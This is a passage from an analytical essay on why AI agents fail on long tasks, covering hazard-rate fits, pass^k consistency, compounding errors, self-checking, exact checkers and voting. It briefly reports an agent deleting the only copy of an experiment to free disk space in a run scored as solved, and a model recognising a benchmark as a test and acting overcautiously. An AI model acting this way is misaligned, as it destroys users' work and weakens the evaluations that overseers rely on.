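The last column compares each average with the average for tasks one hour shorter, which gives the apparent hazard rate to someone who sees only the averages. This rate falls from 27.5% to 5.5%, although the agent's chance of failing in the next hour never falls during any task. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so nearly all the longer tasks it completes are easy ones. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard rate of 27.5% would predict 8% success on eight-hour tasks, but the true figure is 33%.

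Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with k at or below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, as long as the rates differ between tasks. The same is true of any METR logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. All four models in the earlier table meet this condition. Such curves could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but the Weibull fit still gave a k of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had changed Ord's mind.

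Hamilton's result is thus reasonable evidence about how success rates change with task length, which is all someone needs to choose between a one-hour and a four-hour task. It isn't evidence that getting through the first hour makes an agent less likely to fail afterwards. It is also weak evidence about whether people correct errors better than agents do, because a mixture of skilled and unskilled people would lower the human k in the same way.

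### Evidence from repeated runs

Running an agent several times on each task can show how much the risk of failure differs between tasks. METR reports results for GPT-5 on tasks near its 50% horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, about a third never and the rest sometimes. If it had an even chance of solving each task, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only 3% of the tasks.

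*KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, reports a similar split. The assistant ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. It solved 39 tasks in all five runs, 31 in only some runs and 19 in none. These results, and the high agreement between runs that Nguyen and Fithian found across METR's data, are evidence that real task sets can be a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

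Repeated runs also offer some evidence about how risk changes within a task. In the example above, two runs at a one-hour task both succeed on 90% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones. The average is 57.6%, the same as the success rate of a single run at a two-hour task. Zhao shows that the two rates must match whenever each task has a constant hazard and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the mix is the same but an agent succeeds on both one-hour runs more often than on a single two-hour run, the second hour must be riskier than the first.

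METR's data tend to support this. Zhao cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's calculation of the task length at which four runs all succeed half of the time. Averaged across models, this length is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it 4 times shorter. On this reading, the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord concluded from the Weibull fits.

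That conclusion is fragile too. In Zhao's main analysis of METR's newer collection, nine of ten leading models had a clearly rising hazard, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The calculation also assumes that the beginning of a long task is no harder than a short task, and Zhao found a case where this is false.

The test used chains of simple arithmetic. Each step multiplies the previous result by one number from a list and adds another. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, got all 24 steps of a chain right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them right in only 573 runs. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same effect on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

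Neither model was acting as an agent, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how large the effect is in METR's tasks. But it establishes that a longer task can be harder from the start, and we can't distinguish this from a risk that builds up along the way using only pass-or-fail results at the end of a task. Zhao recommends that benchmarks also record whether a run is still correct at fixed checkpoints. Until they do, we won't know whether the hazard within a task rises, falls or stays constant. There is much stronger evidence that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty.

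### Succeeding every time

For a company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day, consistency may matter more than the shape of a curve. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on customer service for a simulated shop and airline, introduced a measure for this called pass^k. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, the estimate for that task is

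pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits work such as programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that succeeded, but it is little comfort to a customer whose refund went to someone else.

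GPT-4o succeeded at 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and at 25% on all eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1*. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been only 2% (0.61^8). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends routinely comparing pass^k, the share of tasks solved on all k attempts, with the single-run success rate raised to the power k. When pass^k is well above that value, the runs share some hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task.

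More recent tests show the same pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A run passed only if it left the right records in the database and changed nothing else. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) used eight runs per task, and *Incident-Arena* (2026) calculated pass^5 for 20 tasks. The last column of the table shows what pass^k would be if all tasks were equally hard and all runs were independent.

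| Test | Model | One run | k | All k runs | Single-run rate to the power k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61% | 8 | 25% | 2% |
| Business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Business tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% | under 0.01% |
| FinancialAuditBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 8 | 44% | 5% |
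| FinancialAuditBench | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 8 | 13% | 0.1% |
| FinancialAuditBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 8 | 18% | under 0.01% |
| Incident-Arena | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 5 | 33% | 7% |

Models with similar averages can fail in different ways. Claude Opus 5 solved 241 of the 507 business tasks in all 20 runs, which accounts for most of its successes. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so its results were mixed on nearly four-fifths of them. A manager could make Opus 5 much more dependable by not assigning it the tasks it tends to fail. That would help less with Qwen3.8-27B, which might fail on almost any task, although retrying would help it more.

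A model with a higher average score can even be less dependable. On *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra beat Gemini 3.8 Flash by 16 percentage points on a single run but solved fewer tasks consistently across all eight runs. A model's consistency can also differ between benchmarks. On 45 data analysis tasks in *CausalDS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's success barely depended on how often it had to repeat a task, while two open-weight models became much less dependable over several attempts.

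Twenty successes in a row are far from enough to establish 99% reliability. An agent that succeeds at a task 86% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 20 runs. In a year of daily use, Opus 5 would probably fail occasionally at some of the 241 tasks that it "always" solved.

### Whether consistency has kept pace with average success

A group at Princeton University has made the most systematic attempt to track reliability over time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures between them:

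- Consistency is whether repeated runs lead to the same outcome, through similar actions and at a similar cost.
- Robustness is whether the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm results.

The study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench. It left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

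Average success rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were rephrased.

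By this measure, consistency has not risen as fast as average success, but part of the difference comes from how the score is calculated. For each task, the group calculates outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. An agent that fails every run is therefore perfectly consistent, and as it improves, its score has to fall before it can rise again.

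The figures in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* fit this explanation. The least accurate agent, with a success rate of 17%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. Agents that succeed between 44% and 71% of the time score from 0.55 to 0.73. The four most accurate, which succeed at least 74% of the time, score from 0.81 to 0.87. An agent that went from 17% to 80% success would barely raise its consistency score, though it would be far more useful.

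The overall score has a similar problem. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent, so a third of the score has little room to grow. The Princeton results are good evidence that agents still behave inconsistently, but weaker evidence that dependable success has stagnated. A record of pass^k on the same tasks over several years would test for stagnation more directly.

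Since failures cluster on particular tasks, an agent that could identify the tasks it had failed could ask for help with only those. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and calculated how often it rated a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. The 15 agents on the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate of them, which succeeds 80% of the time, scores 0.54. Its ratings barely distinguish its failures from its successes, so a company that used it would need another way to find the failures.

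## What goes wrong during long runs

Researchers can test whether agents become more error-prone as they work by making every step of a task equally easy and scoring each one. In these experiments, accuracy falls as the task goes on, partly because earlier mistakes make new ones more likely.

### How one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving the models the knowledge and the plan they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan was to take the one word provided each turn, look up its number, and add it to a running total.

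The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, and at first they answered without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to fall below 50%. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first turn differed little.

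The decline could have come from the growing amount of text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the record was error-free, so length alone caused some of the decline. The more errors the record contained, the further accuracy fell, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in a likely way, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the record was error-free, but errors in the record made them less accurate too.

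The Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, which write out intermediate working before they answer, were however about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their working didn't refer to earlier answers, and the words they needed to recalculate the total were still in the record. Agents often can't start afresh like this, because ignoring a mistake doesn't restore a deleted file or recover a payment to the wrong supplier.

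Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models whole lists of words at once and searched for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six words. The table shows results for reasoning models in September 2025, with the error rate per step implied by p^n.

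| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

Newer models can presumably go further, but the closest later experiments, in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), used an even simpler task, adding 1 to a counter at every step. Qwen3 models of the same sizes kept the counter accurate at lengths where the running total had failed. Inserting blocks of extra text into the record reduced the counter's accuracy far more than that of the other work within each step, which suggests that keeping track of progress is more easily disrupted.

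Self-conditioning also occurs in tasks other than sums. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested ten frontier and open-weight models and found that wrong answers in the record led them to fail problems they could otherwise solve. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more likely the models were to repeat them, even when the answers were random. Training on examples that contained errors reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

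Sinha and colleagues checked whether the same thing happens to agents by reading failed runs from three benchmarks, which other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because whether a step in such a task is correct is often a matter of opinion.

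*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has firmer numbers, from runs where people had checked the label on every step. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use, which here means work at a command line. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time. Wrong steps may not cause all of this increase. Agents make more errors throughout a hard task, so an error is also a sign that the task is hard.

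This clustering, like the unreadable invoices described earlier, makes p^n too pessimistic about flawless runs. At the software engineering rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong over many steps (0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596)). With p at 95.2%, the formula gives a 25% chance of completing 28 steps, the average length of these runs, without an error. But an agent that has made no error yet has only a 3% chance of making one at the next step, so its chance of a flawless run is 0.97^28, or 43%. Clustering also makes a run harder to rescue once it has gone wrong.

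### Where agents break as tasks lengthen

To see where agents would fail, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. They either added steps that agents could not skip or joined several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, and collected more than 3,100 runs.

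As subtasks were added, success held steady or declined gently at first and then dropped sharply, rather than falling by a constant proportion each time. On websites the drop came after very little lengthening, while agents working with operating systems and databases remained moderately successful for longer. With the robot arms, almost any lengthening caused a steep fall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the breaking point depends on the model and the domain.

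The robot results are far worse than p^n would predict. GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time on the shortest tasks, then 41%, 26% and 7% as they grew longer. Even if the tasks had doubled in length at each level, the formula would give 86%, 74% and 54%. However, the model had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, without feedback from one movement before choosing the next, so it wasn't acting as an agent in the usual sense.

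For websites and operating systems, Wang and colleagues started from tasks on which GPT-5-mini had scored 100% in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the model might have done worse in a second run even on tasks of the same length. This makes the size of the early drop uncertain, but it's less of a problem for the finding that domains differ, since the tasks in both domains were selected this way and the model's performance still broke down at different points.

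Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories, and a run could belong to more than one.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Something changes and the agent doesn't notice | It keeps using a database column's old name |
| Instruction | The request is vague, or the agent misses part of it | It invents its own definition of a lost customer |
| False assumption | The agent treats a guess as a fact | It assumes who owns a file without checking |
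| Planning error | The steps are wrong or in the wrong order | It deletes a backup before the transfer is complete |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying an instruction still in its record | It buys a refurbished item after being told "new only" |
| History error accumulation | The agent builds on an earlier mistake | It reuses a table that still includes deleted entries |
| Memory limitation | Information no longer fits in the record | It loses figures it needs for a comparison |

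The last three occur mainly in long tasks. Environment, instruction and planning errors, together with accumulated mistakes, made up 72.5% of failures, while false assumptions and the two kinds of memory problem made up 27.5%. A language model classified most of the failures. It agreed well with a human annotator on a sample of 40 runs, but two human experts agreed somewhat less well with each other, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

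In one run, an agent that had to find the total of a customer's latest cancelled order kept opening the video games page instead. At step 32 it found the total, $365.42, and noted that it would report the figure after visiting the video games page. It was still returning to that page when it reached the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues argue that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix such problems, but results from two 2025 models aren't enough to establish that.

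### A simulated year in business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on a job made up of easy decisions. The agent operates a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, and a single run uses more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into "meltdown" loops of irrelevant activity, from which they rarely recovered.

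These collapses showed no clear connection with when the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) filled up, so running out of room doesn't seem to explain them. p^n doesn't describe this job well either, because small errors reduce the profit without ruining the run. A bad order may cost the agent a few dollars, but it can still trade the next day.

The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is messier. The agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can, while some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second in September with $14,428, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Grok 4.7 made $10,537, and Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its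 predecessor.

The best models no longer seem to collapse. Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either side of Astra's five-run average. If one run had ended with nothing, the other four would have had to average about $19,400 to reach the same overall average, and the margin would have been more than three times as wide. A collapse that happens in one run out of ten could easily not appear in five, but Andon Labs also reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year.

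These agents still make much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance. At this level, the gap probably depends more on how well an agent trades than on whether it stays coherent.

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. The model correctly identified the scenario as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. This caution probably lost it money throughout the year.

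### Where coding runs go wrong

Coding agents leave detailed records, which makes it easier to see when they fail. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, divided 16,758 runs into searching for the relevant code, reading it and editing it. Among failures caused by poor edits, the most common pattern was that the agent wrote correct code and then overwrote it or kept changing it. In five cases, the agent's code was identical to the reference solution before the agent changed it. The agent would have succeeded in these runs if it had stopped earlier.

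A warning sign can also appear late in a run. *Strained Coherence* (2026) looked for moments when an agent states a conflict in its own reasoning and carries on regardless. In 44 runs by a Qwen model, those with such a moment failed 47 percentage points more often than the others. The moment typically came about 83% of the way through. A second model showed a weaker difference that could have been due to chance, so the finding is tentative.

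Other errors happen early in a task but only show up later. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how well models choose between ways forward at forks in long tasks, and they chose worse when the consequences were further away. Giving them more room to reason hardly helped. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.2 percentage points and raised that of the related GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2. Reasoning protected models from the effects of their earlier errors in the sums that Sinha and colleagues set, but it can't supply evidence that only appears later in the work.

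Rahman and colleagues found that in runs that went wrong, the first mistake was most often in reasoning or planning (46% of those runs). Invalid commands and other faulty actions were more common overall, but usually followed from an earlier error. The share of mistakes that resulted from earlier ones rose from 42% in the first third of a run to 61% in the last third. This may explain part of the decline in accuracy that *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* measured.

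After making a mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In software engineering the figure was 72% because a failing test or an error message exposed the mistake, which agents caught through their own reasoning in only about a quarter of cases. In computer use, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, also describes a "no-recovery bottleneck" in which one early mistake spreads through the rest of a run.

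In about 43% of the failed runs, Rahman and colleagues could find no single turning point, and the problem built up gradually. The last step looked correct in 84% of failed runs, so the end of a run was also a poor guide to what had happened. Agents could also cause damage in runs that passed. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

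### Slips, wrong assumptions and lost goals

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that independent compounding is "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a simple default to compare data with. The step-by-step evidence supports their conclusion, because error rates depend on what has already happened in a run.

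Chen and colleagues go further and suggest that runs either go well or derail completely, for reasons nobody can yet predict. This is less certain, because their main evidence is the original Vending-Bench, and the best models of 2026 don't seem to derail in its successor. They also cite the warning signs in *Strained Coherence* as a case where agents do worse than they would if errors at each step were independent. But the signs show only that errors are connected, and connected errors can make a flawless run more likely, as the software engineering figures above illustrate.

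Separating failures by how they depend on task length may be more useful. A slip is an error in something the agent normally gets right, such as misreading a digit on an invoice. The agent can slip at any step, so p^n describes slips well if they are independent and nobody corrects them.

The risk of a wrong early assumption doesn't necessarily grow with every step. If an agent decides at the start that all invoices are in dollars, it can do the later steps correctly and still pay the wrong amount on the euro invoices. The chance of making that assumption is much the same whether 10 steps follow or 1,000. Longer tasks may require more such decisions, but the risk depends on the number of decisions, which can be far smaller than the number of steps.

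An agent can also lose its goal, when it drifts to another task or stops following one of its instructions. One agent that Wang and colleagues tested was listing the sizes of text files when it abruptly began counting the files in a system folder, and it gave that count as its answer. Chen and colleagues describe how software that condenses a long record to save space can drop a safety rule given at the start of the run. The rule looks unimportant until the agent is about to break it. The risk of losing a goal grows with the length of the run, but it may grow less evenly than p^n assumes, because a single round of condensing could remove a rule.

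A rough formula for all three is

task success rate = a × g × p^n

where a is the chance that the agent's early assumptions are right, g is the chance that it keeps its goal to the end, and p now covers only slips. Suppose that a is 90%, p is 99.9% and the agent never loses its goal. On a 10-step task it succeeds 89% of the time, and wrong assumptions cause about nine in ten of its failures, so halving the rate of slips would barely help. On a 1,000-step task it succeeds 33% of the time, and halving the rate of slips would raise that to 55%.

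## How checking, retrying and splitting tasks reduce errors

A chain of steps can be far more reliable than p^n predicts if something catches errors along the way and the agent can try again. An agent that works straight through a 50-step task, with an independent 99% chance of success at each step, completes it about 60% of the time (0.99^50). Suppose the task is instead split into five segments of ten steps, with a checker after each one. A checker is a test, program, model or person that accepts or rejects the agent's work. If the checker rejects a segment, the agent restarts that segment, making at most three attempts at each.

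A single try at a ten-step segment succeeds 90.4% of the time (0.99^10). If the checker is perfect, a segment fails only when all three tries fail, which happens less than once in a thousand segments, and the whole task succeeds 99.6% of the time. The agent takes about 55 steps on average instead of 50, not counting the checks. Without splitting the task, one perfect check at the end and up to three tries would give a success rate of 94%, and the agent would take about 78 steps on average because any mistake would mean repeating all 50.

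Real checkers miss errors. Suppose this one accepts every correct segment but also a fifth of the wrong ones. The success rate falls to about 90%, and more tries barely raise it. If q is the chance that one try is correct and m is the checker's miss rate, the share of accepted segments that are correct is

q / (q + m(1 − q))

With q at 90.4% and m at 20%, this share is 97.9%, and all five segments are correct 90% of the time. The number of tries doesn't appear in the expression because trying again replaces only work that the checker has rejected. Once the agent has enough tries, the miss rate limits how often the accepted work is correct.

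| Wrong segments accepted | Correct segments rejected | Task success, up to 3 tries | Task success, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.6% | 100% |
| 10% | None | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | None | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | None | 77% | 77% |
| None | 50% | 41% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 37% | 81% |

Rejecting correct work is less serious than accepting wrong work. A checker that rejects half of all correct segments leaves most tasks unfinished after three tries, but more tries solve the problem, and the owner knows in the meantime that the task isn't done. Nobody notices an error that the checker has accepted. Wrongly rejecting work also lets more errors through, as the last row shows, because each unnecessary retry is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong segment.

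Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that putting more computing power into retries does not remove this ceiling. On two sets of short programming problems whose tests miss some errors, weaker models also had more of their wrong answers accepted, so no number of retries could match a single try by a sufficiently strong model. The best number of tries was often below ten. Retrying can do harm when the agent can't solve some of the problems. If the agent always gets a segment wrong and the checker misses a fifth of errors at random, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong version is 49% within three tries and 89% within ten.

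### How well models check their own work

Having an agent check its own work is usually the cheapest option. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for ten agents on 89 command-line tasks. They found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests. They could then compare the agent's first round of checks with the test results.

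| Agent | First solution correct | Wrong solutions caught | Caught errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 49% | 57% |

The agents almost always checked their work, although their instructions didn't tell them to, and the work they did after the first solution raised their success rate by 25 percentage points on average. They still missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. The strongest models caught a smaller share than the weakest ones, perhaps because their remaining errors are subtler, but they were better at repairing the ones they caught.

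When an agent's checks found no error, the solution was correct 52% of the time. This rate was low partly because the tasks were hard. If 90% of first solutions had been correct and the agents had judged them equally well, solutions that passed the checks would have been correct about 95% of the time. An agent that checked each segment of the 50-step task this well would succeed about 79% of the time with three tries, roughly halfway between the success rates with no checker and with a perfect one.

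Agents probably catch more errors by the end of a run than these rates show, because the rates cover only the first round of checks. GPT-5.5 gained 29 points, and about 19 of those points came from repairing errors caught in that round, so it must have fixed others later. Developers can also train models to check their work. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over from small models to check and repair their solutions, then trained the small models on those checks and repairs. This raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 46% to 63%.

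Self-checking becomes less useful when repeated. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models became worse at recognising correct answers over successive rounds of correction, although they still changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Models may also be biased towards their own mistakes, which is a reason to have a different model do the checking. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), all six models tested on questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

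A model can check work by reading it or by writing a program that tests it, and the typical errors differ. Models that check by reading tend to accept too much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a research review, cites a test on maths problems in which a model accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones. Some models are also easy to fool. When answers consisted of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted them 81% of the time and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6% of the time.

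Checking programs written by models tend to reject too many valid solutions. For instance, a program that tests for one expected file name will reject a good solution that uses another. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote such programs for agents' tasks. Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 4% and 21% of wrong solutions and rejected between 30% and 79% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall. With a checker like this, the agent in the 50-step example would need many more tries, and some errors would still get through.

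Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning unless something outside the model supplies evidence. Luo and colleagues describe a run in which a proof-checking program supplied such evidence. An agent had to complete a proof that a + b equals b + a. Its first version looked finished, but the program rejected it and identified the line at fault. The agent corrected that line, ran the program again and stopped when the proof passed.

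### Tasks with exact checkers

Some of the longest successful agent runs of 2026 were on tasks where a program could check whether the result was right. In September, an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the proof and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. Quanta Magazine reports that the system used 10,000 agents. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they took 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

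A search for a proof can survive thousands of failed attempts, provided that somebody can recognise the one that works. If every one of those 2.7 million messages had needed to be right, the project would have been hopeless at any plausible error rate. The project used Lean only at the end, so the agents must have relied on their own judgement to decide which ideas to pursue. Errors in that judgement could waste effort, but they couldn't get a false proof past the final check. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they wanted to prove.

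Until recently, checking work with a formal proof was too laborious for most purposes. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that formal proofs used to be excruciatingly tedious to write, but that several recent AI solutions to open conjectures have come with one. Agents have therefore made an exact checker much easier to use, at least in mathematics.

Software tests are less exact. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of the successes on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how much work it takes to write better tests. He had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Over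 two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system.

Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the agents' working environment, and writes that the checker has to be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem. The agents made good progress while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass. They got stuck on compiling Linux because it was one enormous test, and all 16 agents kept finding the same bug and overwriting each other's repairs. Carlini split this long task into many short ones, each with its own check, by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to involve the selected files, and the agents could narrow it down further.

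The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, but it couldn't replace an established one. The code it produced was inefficient, it relied on GCC for one part of booting Linux, and towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones. So a good checker let the agents work unsupervised for two weeks, but it didn't give them abilities the model lacked.

### Voting when there is no checker

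Many steps have no test to show whether they are right. For these, a system can ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed up to five or six disks but failed completely with more.

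Meyerson and colleagues split the task as finely as possible, with one call to the model for each move. Each call contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model output its move and the resulting position, which went into the next call. No call included the rest of the history, so a long record full of earlier errors couldn't affect the model's next move.

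For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case for voting. If the system waits for a lead of k votes, it picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A model that has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, and answers only once per move, would have practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If the model answers each move repeatedly until one answer leads by two votes, the chance of a flawless solution rises to 35%. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to 99.9%.

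Before counting votes, the system also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Short answers were wrong about one time in a thousand, while those above roughly 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. These long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding them helped mainly because the confused answers tended to occur on the same moves, where they might have outvoted the right answer.

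The system made every move correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, because larger models would have cost more in total even if they had made fewer errors. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move, since few moves needed more.

The cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. The necessary lead, k, rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total cost is proportional to s × ln s. With p at 99.9%, a task of a billion steps would need a lead of four votes instead of three for the same chance of success. This depends on splitting the task finely. If each call covered many moves, two answers would seldom match in full, and the cost of getting enough matching votes would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

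Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. One move nearly failed this condition and took 18 rounds of votes. The model received each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top, and on this move it often read a list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14 for the top disk of a peg when the top disk was disk 2, so it voted for an illegal move. The right answer eventually won, but if the model had misread the list slightly more often than it read it correctly, more votes would have made the wrong result more certain.

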